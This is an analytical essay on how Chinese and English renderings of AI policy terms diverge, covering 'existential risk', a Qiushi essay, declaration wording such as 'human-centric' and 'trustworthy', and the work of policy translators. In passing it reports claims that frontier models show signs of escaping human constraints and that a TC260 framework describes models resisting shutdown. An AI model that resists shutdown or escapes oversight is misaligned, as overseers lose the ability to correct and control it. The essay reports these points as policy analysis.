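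Shengcun fengxian is probably the best general choice. But China's government also uses shengcun in shengcunquan (生存权), a basic human right that it translates as the "right to subsistence", so the word can suggest food and shelter as well as the survival of the species. Both ideas appear in one sentence of Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect. In the Chinese text, he warns that humanity's long-term shengcun fengxian and ordinary people's monthly shengji (生计, "livelihood") are now arriving together. Miailhe clearly means two different things, but the two words share a character and a hurried reader could confuse them.

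Academic authors sometimes add a suffix, as in shengcunxing fengxian (生存性风险, "survival-type risk"). Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), in *人工智能生存性风险*, translate this as "existential risks" in their English title. They trace it to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and treat human extinction as the possible end point. But in their abstract they also say it is already causing social problems with algorithms and employment. An English-speaking researcher who saw only the title would expect a paper about human extinction and might not expect it to discuss unemployment.

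Cunzai fengxian is the most literal translation and probably the worst. It can remind readers of existentialism, which is cunzai zhuyi (存在主义, "existence-ism"). A bigger problem is that cunzai is also an ordinary verb meaning "to exist", so a headline that put "AI" in front of cunzai fengxian would normally mean "AI carries risks". The word can also mean "real". Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of a Party journal, describes loss of control as a zhenshi cunzai (真实存在, "really existing") risk. A careless translator could turn that into "a truly existential risk", which is a much stronger claim.

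Miejue fengxian is the clearest of the five and the right translation when a text is about extinction. Popular writing often uses huimie renlei (毁灭人类, "destroy humanity") instead, as in the headline of the Miailhe interview. That headline also includes Miailhe's 20% probability of disaster, which people in a meeting could confuse with the 20% share of the population in the Brookings glossary.

The other two terms are vaguer. Zainan (灾难) is the everyday word for disasters such as earthquakes and floods. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"), a People's Daily dialogue from January 2026, the AI scientist Zeng Yi warns that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from human values might have zainanxing houguo (灾难性后果, "disastrous consequences"). The phrase leaves unclear whether Zeng means the deaths of millions of people or of everyone.

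*Jiduan fengxian* ("extreme risk") entered the discussion partly through translation. A Tsinghua University translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) uses it in the title. The English abstract covers large-scale social harm and malicious use as well as an "irreversible loss of human control", so the Chinese term's vagueness here comes from the original.

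Older Chinese research used different terms. In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), Wang Yanyu (2020) put the dangers of future human-level AI under zhongda fengxian (重大风险, "major risk"), a phrase officials also apply to local government debt and financial crises. Wang's keywords also include zhihui zhishi (致毁知识, "knowledge that leads to destruction"), which is more vivid but covers only dangerous knowledge. A search of Chinese journals for one standard translation of "existential risk" would miss both terms.

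### "Existential" for whom?

As in Chinese, the word for "existential" in French (*existentiel*), Russian (ekzistentsialnyi, экзистенциальный) and Arabic (wujudi, وجودي) applies to existentialist philosophy as well as to threats. The Japanese term jitsuzonteki risuku (実存的リスク) begins with the existentialists' own word for existence. Some Japanese writers prefer sonbō risuku (存亡リスク, "survival-or-ruin risk"), which avoids the link with existentialism.

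A more political confusion concerns whose existence is in danger. Diplomats generally use "existential threat" for a danger to a state. In March 2022, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told CNN that Russia could use nuclear weapons if there were an existential threat to the country. A diplomat who hears "existential risk from AI" might reasonably think of a cyberattack on the state or political collapse.

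Official texts haven't settled what these terms mean. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN member states warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but defined neither. Adding "humanity" to the phrase would remove much of the doubt in any of these languages.

### What the Qiushi essay means

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. One sentence drew attention abroad. Its three parts make claims of different strength.

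In one sentence, Qing Yuan makes three claims with different degrees of certainty. Qing Yuan states as fact that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, then writes that AI may develop goals that don't match human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, zhineng baofa), and that there may even be major anquan risks that "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存, weixie renlei shengcun). An English summary that made all three claims sound equally certain, or equally speculative, would distort the sentence.

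The second part is the hardest to translate. "Intelligence explosion" is a technical term for a process in which AI improves itself, the improved version makes further improvements, and ability rises very quickly. The more literal Chinese translation is zhineng baozha (智能爆炸), which uses the word for a bomb going off. Baofa means "to burst out" and is used for volcanoes, epidemics and wars, but also for a boom in an industry. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, translates the baofa phrase as "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers understand a looser "intelligence burst".

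The loose reading is possible. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei, writing in the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, used baofa for the rise of deep learning, a boom that didn't involve a machine rewriting itself. Qing Yuan also doesn't write "if there is" a baofa, so the phrase could refer to the rapid progress already under way.

But the context favours the technical meaning. A paragraph earlier, Qing Yuan says that advanced AI agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes their limits hard to predict. Goals that drift from human expectations are also a standard part of the argument about an intelligence explosion, but have no obvious connection with an industry boom. "Intelligence explosion" is therefore the better translation, ideally with the Chinese beside it.

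The phrase on survival is easier because it uses an ordinary verb and object, which avoids the need for a noun meaning "existential risk". It doesn't contain the word for extinction, and the essay still classes the risks it describes as anquan risks, along with deepfakes and attacks on power grids.

Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this sentence in Qiushi the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The wording was probably deliberate, since Qiushi's website republished the section on challenges as a separate article on 27 November and left the sentence unchanged.

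Earlier articles in the same journal were more cautious. In June, Yang listed panic about machines replacing people among the "fogs" of misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. In July, Zhong Yan attributed the idea of a threat to human survival to Elon Musk, and balanced it with the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The November article made the claim about survival without attributing it to anyone else. Different people wrote the three pieces, so the change may reflect a range of opinion as much as a trend.

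The rest of the essay is mostly about other subjects. Qing Yuan devotes far more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, and criticises governments that use export controls and stretch the idea of national security. The essay calls for red lines and human control but not for slower development. It also recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. An American delegate who had read only the famous sentence might wrongly expect talks to start with superintelligence.

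### The charge of "fearmongering"

Chinese reactions to similar warnings from America had been much colder two months before the essay. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

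Global Times covered the story under a headline about a mori jinggao (末日警告, "doomsday warning"), which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The article reported the fear that AI could destroy humanity within this decade, but the headline gave the timing only as "in the future". The headline also put "doomsday warning" in quotation marks, which somewhat distanced the newspaper from the claim.

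The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". The English word could stand for Chinese phrases with quite different meanings. Weiyan songting (危言耸听, "alarming words to startle listeners") suggests that a danger is exaggerated, while zhizao konghuang (制造恐慌, "to manufacture panic") is more an attack on the speaker's motives. A government could use the second phrase about American companies and still believe the danger was real.

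On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI that, as Thorbecke notes, doesn't mention human extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could undermine social stability. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* describes the ministry's worry that cheap, persuasive AI-generated text could threaten the Party's hold on power, which could be called an existential risk to the Party rather than to humanity. The next day, TC260 released the version of its risk framework that describes models resisting shutdown.

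Chen's silence is compatible with Qing Yuan's warning, since a security minister and a writer on global governance have different jobs. But official Chinese texts do seem more sympathetic to talk of a threat to humanity when it supports international governance than when it accompanies American calls for a slowdown. Smith's article shows why Chinese officials might be suspicious. Its subtitle says that "we need to make CHINA properly scared", which a hostile reader could easily call fearmongering.

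### Is defining the risk a contest?

Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS had offered a general explanation a year earlier in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025). Dong asks why, if AI threatens everyone's survival, governments sign declarations and then go back to competing, and answers that defining the risk has become part of the competition.

Dong argues that governments choose a story about AI risk that suits them and then work out the threats from it, whereas they normally identify a danger before designing rules for it. In this account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience in regulation. Dong also argues that China's description of AI safety as a "global public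 good" challenges Western dominance.

A delegation might understand the term "existential risk" and still resist it, because accepting it as the heading for a meeting could mean accepting that the most advanced American models, and the people who build them, are the main subject.

It describes the United States less well. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from its institute's name three months before Dong's article, so the talk of existential risk came mainly from researchers and companies. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain the warnings from Coxon, who gave up his job, or Hubinger, who said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Chinese scientists such as Zeng give similar warnings and have no American company to promote. A warning may also be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it.

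Dong partly accepts this, writing that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and still wants solid technical research and emergency plans. Dong also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation anyone can measure. But measurement alone didn't set the Brookings thresholds. American planners could calculate how many people a given number of warheads would kill, and still had to decide that 20% was the figure that mattered.

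Something similar is true of AI. Nobody can run an experiment to check Hubinger's 10%, and Miailhe's 20% is also a judgment, which he takes from leading scientists. But laboratories can measure whether a model resists shutdown or helps a novice make a pathogen, and epidemiologists can estimate how many people that pathogen would kill. Two governments could use such estimates to agree on a threshold for urgent talks, such as a credible risk of a million deaths, without using the word "existential" in the agreement.

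## Human-centric, trustworthy and AI for good in declarations

Governments that disagree about which AI risks matter most still sign declarations about what AI should be like. Most of these call for "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI, and many add that it should be used "for good". Hardly anyone objects to these phrases, partly because each government can interpret them in its own way.

### Humans, people and "the people"

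In the European Union, "human-centric" is mainly about the individual. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by an EU expert group in 2019, explain it as respect for fundamental rights, which they base on human dignity. The AI Act names "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of its purposes, alongside protecting the rights in the EU's Charter. Japan's 2019 principles for ningen chūshin (人間中心, "human at the centre") AI also start from dignity.

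Official English translations use "people-centered" for two different Chinese phrases. The older is yi ren wei ben (以人为本, "take people as the root"). It appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient book of advice for rulers, in a passage on how a state is secure if its people are in good order. Hu Jintao made it a Party slogan in the early 2000s, when official translators usually rendered it as "putting people first".

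The newer phrase, yi renmin wei zhongxin (以人民为中心, "take the people as the centre"), is Xi's. China Daily's *Xictionary* (2024) dates his "people-centered development" to a Party meeting in October 2015. Renmin means "the people" as a political body, whereas ren can mean any human being. In a 1957 speech, Mao Zedong counted the classes and groups that supported building socialism as renmin, and called those who resisted it enemies of the people.

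Xi's own definition of "people-centered" keeps the Party in charge. *What is China's 'people-centered philosophy'?* (Kuhn, 2020), a commentary for Chinese state television, lists four points Xi made in May 2020. The first is that the Party should give the people a better life by uniting and leading them. Kuhn adds that foreigners may hear a platitude where Chinese officials hear an instruction that affects their careers.

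Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 uses the older phrase, yi ren wei ben. The official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls for "a people-centered approach", so an English reader can't tell which of the two Chinese phrases it translates. The Decoding China Project treats "people" as a political category even in yi ren wei ben, and contrasts the slogan with the aim of empowering individuals. That reading fits the slogan's domestic use better than its use in the Initiative, which is about renlei (人类, "humankind"). But the Initiative refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" and never mentions human rights in either language. It protects individuals more narrowly, through clauses on privacy and discrimination.

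Suppose a city installs facial recognition cameras. Burglaries fall and most residents are pleased, but every week the system wrongly identifies a few people as suspects. Under the European idea, those people have a claim against the city even if everyone else likes the cameras, although the law may allow some limits on their rights. Under yi renmin wei zhongxin, officials would mostly ask whether the cameras serve the people as a whole, and the Party makes the final decision on that. Yi ren wei ben could support either approach.

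This difference disappears in the official Chinese text of a UN resolution of March 2024. In English, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) calls for AI to be "human-centric" and, a few lines later, describes the potential of such AI to promote and protect human rights "while keeping the human person at the centre". "The human person" is a phrase from human rights law that stresses the individual. The Chinese text uses yi ren wei ben for both phrases. That is a reasonable translation, but a Chinese official will recognise a familiar slogan and may not notice the reference to individuals.

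### Trustworthy according to whom?

The EU's 2019 guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. NIST, the US standards institute, published the main American list in its voluntary 2023 risk framework, which names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The two lists overlap heavily, but NIST's begins with whether a system is valid and reliable, which is more an engineering concern than a legal one.

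In Brookings' glossary, the American experts in the dialogue with Tsinghua CISS acknowledged that defining trustworthiness in a testable way "remains a work in progress". They borrowed a definition from computing, under which a system is trustworthy if people can justifiably rely on it. They also discussed users' trust, which is a psychological process, and said there is "currently no method to measure" it.

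Trust and trustworthiness are different, so this admission is less damaging than it sounds. Someone may trust a chatbot that invents legal cases, or distrust a reliable one. Engineers can measure how often a system fails without knowing how anyone feels about it. The claim is also too strong, since psychologists have used questionnaires about trust in automated systems for more than 20 years. However, people's answers may not match what they do.

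Tsinghua CISS's entry for "Trustworthy AI" instead opens with a people-centered approach, the wellbeing of humanity, "social security" and "AI for good", and ends with AI "always under human control". Much of this comes almost word for word from the official English text of the Initiative, which uses it to describe how countries should develop AI in general. An American who looked up the entry to learn what a trustworthy system does would first find a summary of Chinese policy. More technical definitions follow, such as those of reliability and predictability, and are much closer to the American ones.

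In the Initiative, "social security" is a misleading translation of shehui anquan (社会安全), which means the safety of society and can include public order. English speakers will think of pensions and unemployment benefits, which in Chinese are shehui baozhang (社会保障, "social guarantee"). An American might therefore accept "ensuring social security" as a condition for trustworthy AI without realising that it could justify censorship. "Public safety" would be clearer, though it wouldn't make the two governments agree on what endangers the public.

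Under the Chinese definition of transparency, people should be able to understand how a system makes decisions and uses data, but transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests and the interests of all stakeholders". The American definition, the extent to which information about a system is available to individuals, has no such exception.

If a company refuses on national security grounds to tell a foreign evaluator what it trained a model on, the model could still count as transparent under the Chinese definition but would be less transparent under the American one, however good the company's reason. American agencies also keep some AI information secret, including the benchmark that determines which models are "covered frontier models". The two countries may therefore withhold similar information but describe the result differently. Read literally, the phrase "all stakeholders"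 would also let a developer object to publishing embarrassing test results.

The UN resolution adds two translation problems. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" becomes anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai (安全、可靠和值得信赖), literally "safe, reliable and worthy of trust". The translators had presumably already used anquan for "safe" and needed another word for "secure". But kekao also translates "reliable" later in the same sentence, so the Chinese text redundantly requires reliable systems to be reliable. The title also loses the idea of protection from attackers.

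That sentence also changes from a definition in English to a requirement in Chinese. In English, safe, secure and trustworthy systems "are such that they are human-centric, reliable, explainable" and so on. The Chinese version uses bixu (必须, "must"). The difference has little practical effect in a non-binding text, but a Chinese diplomat could quote the sentence as a requirement, and an American diplomat could correctly reply that the English version contains no requirement.

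American officials have lately used a related word, "trusted". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) promoted "trusted AI systems" while announcing support for American exports, and recommended American technology for its low risk of back doors and its lack of "embedded political orthodoxies". "Trusted" here has a lot to do with who the supplier is. Chinese often uses kexin (可信, "can be believed") for both "trusted" and "trustworthy", as in its terms for "trusted computing" and "trustworthy AI", so a translation could make a sales argument read like a reference to a technical standard.

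### "AI for good" and zhineng xiangshan

At the United Nations, "AI for Good" is primarily the name of a platform. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, held its first AI for Good summit in 2017. The 2024 resolution describes the platform's purpose as finding "responsible and practical applications" that advance the UN's development goals. An app that helps farmers recognise crop diseases would be a typical example.

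China's equivalent is zhineng xiangshan (智能向善, "intelligence towards goodness"), which resembles keji xiangshan (科技向善, "technology towards goodness"), a slogan the company Tencent adopted in 2019. The Initiative's official English version uses "developing AI for good", but the paragraph under that heading is mostly about restraint. It calls on countries to obey international law, stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and be prudent about military uses.

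The UN resolution excludes military AI from its scope, while the Chinese principle of zhineng xiangshan covers it. A company that gave away a crop app and also sold targeting software to a militia could still cite the app as AI for good in the UN's sense, but the company would clearly violate zhineng xiangshan. Two delegations that both endorse "AI for good" might therefore disagree about whether weapons belong on the agenda.

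The UN's Chinese translators called the AI for Good platform rengong zhineng zaofu renlei (人工智能造福人类, "AI benefits humankind"). This name suits a programme of useful projects and avoids the Chinese government slogan zhineng xiangshan, which does not appear in the Chinese text of the resolution.

China has used the English phrase "AI for good" consistently since 2023. TC260 put it and "people-centered" in the opening lines of its first risk framework, and Chen, in *AI for good, co-creating the future*, an article on China's approach to governance, calls "AI for good" an "underlying principle". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also calls AI an "international public good", where "good" is a noun. The usual Chinese term for this is gonggong chanpin (公共产品, "public product"), which refers to who can use the technology, not to moral goodness.

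### Who signed and who refused

The phrases appear in most of the main international texts since 2023, but the latest summit declaration dropped one of them:

| Text | "Human-centric" | "Trustworthy" | "Human rights" | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | "People-centered" | Yes | No | Not involved | Author |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed | Agreed |
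| UN resolution, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | Yes | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the first summit text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which calls for AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The UN General Assembly's first AI resolution followed four months later. China wasn't among the 55 countries that sponsored the draft of 11 March, but it had joined the sponsors by the time the resolution was adopted, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that the Assembly adopted it without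 a vote.

The Paris statement went further than either, calling for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025).

Their stated concerns were almost opposite. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address the harder questions of national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech, which Kratsios later described as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Neither government specifically objected to "human-centric" or "trustworthy". Both had accepted those words at Bletchley and at the UN, though under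 different leaders.

The phrase "human rights based" in the Paris text, which China signed, also has a Chinese interpretation. *Human Rights* (Oud, 2025) describes a resolution that China sponsored at the UN Human Rights Council in 2020. The resolution promoted a human rights system based on cooperation between states, with less emphasis on holding governments to account for the rights of individuals. A government with that view can sign the Paris text without planning to change anything.

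In New Delhi a year later, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned countries against international efforts that were "purely symbolic". He also criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The United States and Britain then both endorsed the summit declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found the US endorsement noteworthy after the country's refusal in Paris.

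The text probably explains much of this. The version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), doesn't contain "human-centric", "human rights", "safety", "climate" or "equity". It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and promises respect for national sovereignty. It expresses its values with a phrase in Devanagari script, sarvajan hitaya, sarvajan sukhaya (सर्वजन हिताय, सर्वजन सुखाय), which it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The number of countries and organisations endorsing the declaration rose from an initial 88 to 91, according to *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) in New India Samachar, an Indian government magazine.

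The missing phrase, "human-centric", reappeared in accounts of the summit. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the world had aligned with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of human-centric AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also described the declaration as built around "human-centric" development. Xu's China Daily article, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025), similarly labeled a panel on the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, although none of the speakers it quotes uses the phrase. If reporters can add "human-centric" to an event without anyone noticing, the phrase can't convey much to readers.

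### Do vague words help?

Diplomats sometimes choose vague words deliberately, because governments that would never agree on a definition can still sign the same text. Bletchley is the best example. The United States and China couldn't have settled what human rights require of AI in two days, but they agreed to a text that uses such words and also warns specifically of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador to the UN, defended the 2024 resolution along similar lines as "an important first step". The Paris signatories later reaffirmed plans for a UN scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025.

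It is hard to show that the value words contributed much to this, however. The plan for the panel came from an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In Paris, two countries refused to sign a text even though it used phrases they had both accepted before. Both then signed in New Delhi, along with a much longer list of countries, and that text left out "human-centric" and "human rights". Leaving a contested phrase out seems to have helped more than keeping it vague, though the United States also had American AI to sell at that summit and good reason to please its host.

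The opposite case, that the words commit nobody to anything, is stronger. The city with the face-recognition cameras could be in any of the countries that signed in Paris. A European critic would say its system isn't human-centric, its government would answer that the cameras protect the people, and nothing in the statement would settle the argument. Four days before the summit opened, the EU's governments approved the Paris text as a non-binding instrument ("NBI") in the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration either.

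A slightly stronger sentence in the UN resolution calls on countries to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This at least describes something a government could do wrong. But "impossible" is a very high standard, since the city could argue that careful police officers could use its cameras lawfully.

Better translation would fix "social security" and perhaps restore "the human person" in Chinese, but it wouldn't resolve whether the city has to switch off its cameras. At the panel Xu covered, Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS said that definitions help experts see "where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Negotiators could find their differences over "human-centric" faster by asking each government to name one AI system, preferably one of its own, that the phrase would oblige it to give up.

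## How Chinese AI policy is translated into English

Most foreigners who follow Chinese AI policy can't read Chinese, so they depend on a small number of translators. These translators choose which documents to publish and which words to use, and both choices affect what a delegation expects before it meets the other side.

### The translators

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has its own translation team. The team's manager, Ben Murphy, previously spent 14 years at the CIA in jobs including linguist, analyst and editor, according to his CSET staff profile, *Ben Murphy*. CSET published "dozens of translations" in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), and sees itself as an adviser to the national security community. Anyone can request a translation through a form on its website.

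Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses his free newsletter, ChinAI, to translate long reports in instalments, and asks readers to help translate the rest. Stanford's DigiChina publishes translations and expert commentary, and its editor-in-chief, Graham Webster, adds notes on disputed words. Interpret: China, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), publishes the Chinese and English texts side by side.

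Concordia AI mostly summarises and interprets Chinese AI policy. Its *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 mentions of AI in the plan for 2026 to 2030. The China Media Project publishes journalism and adds the Chinese in brackets after important phrases, which helps readers catch mistakes. Its article on the first version of TC260's risk framework refers to "endemic generative AI risks", but the Chinese in the brackets has no word for "generative". The category covers AI in general, and the official English version calls it "AI's inherent safety risks".

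The Chinese state also translates its own documents. The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature produced the official English version of the decision the Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024. The Chinese text became public on 21 July, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), and the English version was on a Shanghai government website a day later.

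A negotiator can quote an official English translation without having to defend an outside translator's choices. But official translators also depart from the Chinese. The official English title of a 2024 CPC Central Committee document is "Resolution" on *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization*. The Chinese title uses jueding (决定, "decision"), although the Party has a separate word for a resolution, jueyi (决议). NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, stays closer to the original, calling the document a "Decision" on "Chinese-Style Modernization". Someone who searches for only one of the English titles will miss much of the commentary.

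### One standard from source to publication

CSET's translation of TC260's 2024 chatbot standard is an example of careful translation. CSET had translated a draft the previous autumn, so it could tell readers what was new in the final text, such as a required security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. TC260 released the standard on 29 February. Etcetera Language Group, an outside company, translated it, and Murphy edited the translation, which CSET dated 4 April.

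The first page has a summary, the title in both languages, the source, the dates and the names of the translator and editor. It also links to the Chinese text on TC260's website and to a copy on Perma.cc, a service that preserves web pages, so readers can still check the translation if TC260 removes the original.

CSET's work is careful, but it prints the wrong Chinese characters for one term. The English reads "corpus safety", while the Chinese beside it begins with 预料 (yuliao, "to expect") instead of 语料 (yuliao, "language material"). The two words sound the same except for tone. The error doesn't affect people who read only the English, but anyone who searched for the printed characters would find very little.

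Murphy's notes cover company names and the committee's name as well as policy terms. Probably the most useful note explains that "foreign" translates jingwai (境外, "outside the borders"), which includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as other countries. Under the standard, developers who need foreign training data are to balance it with domestic data. A Shenzhen company that trains a model on Hong Kong newspapers would therefore be using "foreign" data, which an English reader would not guess without the note.

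In another note, Murphy explains why CSET replaced "security" with "safety" in TC260's own English title. Translators rarely overrule an author's own English, but Murphy includes the official title in the note, so readers can disagree with him. The drawback is that the standard now has two English names.

### CSET's glossary

Murphy also maintains the public *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* with CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. It lists each Chinese term with its pinyin, an English translation, notes and the date he last changed the entry. Anyone can download it as a spreadsheet and reuse it for non-commercial purposes with credit. Murphy was still updating it in March 2026.

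The glossary is a translator's working list, broader and less tidy than a dictionary of AI policy. It has entries for zero-day vulnerabilities, missiles, a livestock drug and an idiom about loving something too much to part with it. The note on one Chinese Academy of Sciences project reads only "CAS thing." Alan Turing has two entries because Chinese writers spell his name in two ways.

The glossary's header refers readers to separate documentation for its caveats, but Murphy also puts many warnings in the entries. He marks some translations as "tentative", usually because the company or product has no English website, and sometimes explains that he took a name from search results or press reports. Other entries list alternatives. These warnings mostly concern names, which a translator can get factually wrong.

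Policy concepts also need a warning when Chinese authors disagree about them. The glossary entry for AI duiqi (AI对齐), which Murphy last changed in July 2022, gives "AI alignment" without a note. That is the right translation, but readers won't learn from it that Chinese authors disagree about whose values a model should follow. A glossary makes a translator's choices consistent, so any misleading choice will recur in every document.

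### From "security" to "safety/security"

Translators have changed how they render anquan (安全), the Chinese word for both safety and security. Two reports from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body, offer a good comparison.

DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" almost throughout. Algorithms that nobody can explain are a "security" risk, and unemployment caused by AI is a "societal security" risk. The word suits much of the paper, which covers hacking, online censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. But CAICT, the think tank, also cites the Asilomar principles, a set of AI safety principles from 2017, and wants to "improve the consistency of AI with human values", which is close to what English speakers call alignment. A researcher looking for Chinese work on AI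 safety in 2019 might have skipped the paper because of its title.

In ChinAI, Ding called a later CAICT report the *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report covers "value alignment lapses", hallucinations and criminal chatbots, so "safety/security" fits quite well. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" only where the Chinese is ambiguous and chooses one word where the context seems clear.

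The slash shows the ambiguity, but it is clumsy in a long text and nearly useless in speech. It can also suggest that a Chinese author meant both things when the author meant only one and the translator couldn't tell which. Under Sheehan's rule, the translator still has to judge when the context is clear, which is often the point in dispute.

### The Third Plenum's clause on AI

The best-known case is a clause in the Third Plenum decision, jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu (建立人工智能安全监管制度, "establish an AI anquan supervision-and-management system"). The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan prefers the more direct "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", and the China Media Project also uses "supervision and regulation".

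All three use "safety", although a translator could defend "security". In a bilingual text of the decision, anquan appears seven times in the paragraph that contains the clause. The official English translates it as "security" in the heading and in "cybersecurity", as "safety" in four places, including for workplaces, food and drugs, and AI, and with both words for biological risks. The AI clause is in the same Chinese sentence as the cybersecurity clause, so "AI security" would also have been natural.

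The translations differ more over jianguan (监管), which combines supervision and management. In the same decision, the official translators wrote "monitoring" for biological risks, "supervision" for cultural heritage and "oversight" for AI. They also used "oversight" for jiandu (监督, "to supervise"), the Party's word for checks on its own officials. To an American, "oversight" may suggest a congressional committee asking questions, while "regulation" suggests rules that companies must obey. "Regulation" is probably the better choice. China's securities regulator translates the long form of jianguan in its own name as "Regulatory".

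The clause appears in the decision's section on national security, under "public security governance", in a paragraph that begins with emergency response and disaster relief. Sheehan argues from this placement that the clause concerns large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and not AI-generated content.

The bilingual text supports him on AI-generated content. The sentence on generative AI is eleven paragraphs earlier, in the part on culture, alongside news and online opinion. It calls for better "mechanisms for developing and managing" the technology and doesn't contain anquan.

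But we can't tell from the clause's position which large-scale threats the Party meant. The nearest topic is cybersecurity, so the Party may have been thinking of attacks as much as accidents. Follow-up texts didn't settle the question. Sheehan found an official explainer that mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a People's Daily opinion piece that called for "frontier safety technology" for large models. Only the opinion piece sounds much like AI safety as English speakers use the term.

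Sheehan went further in an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, saying that deepfakes would not fall under the concept of AI anquan in Chinese policy documents. This was too narrow, because the first version of TC260's AI anquan framework, published the same month, includes deepfakes and threats to "ideological security". The China Media Project treated the framework as a first sign of what the plenum's system might look like. If this was right, the system would cover political content after all. But TC260 wrote the framework to implement Xi's 2023 initiative, so it is only indirect evidence of what the plenum meant.

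### Xi's remarks to the Politburo

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, and Xi gave a speech. Xinhua published a Chinese summary the next day, and at least three English versions followed. CSET translated Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) within two days. CSIS published a bilingual text, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Xinhua's official English version is *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025).

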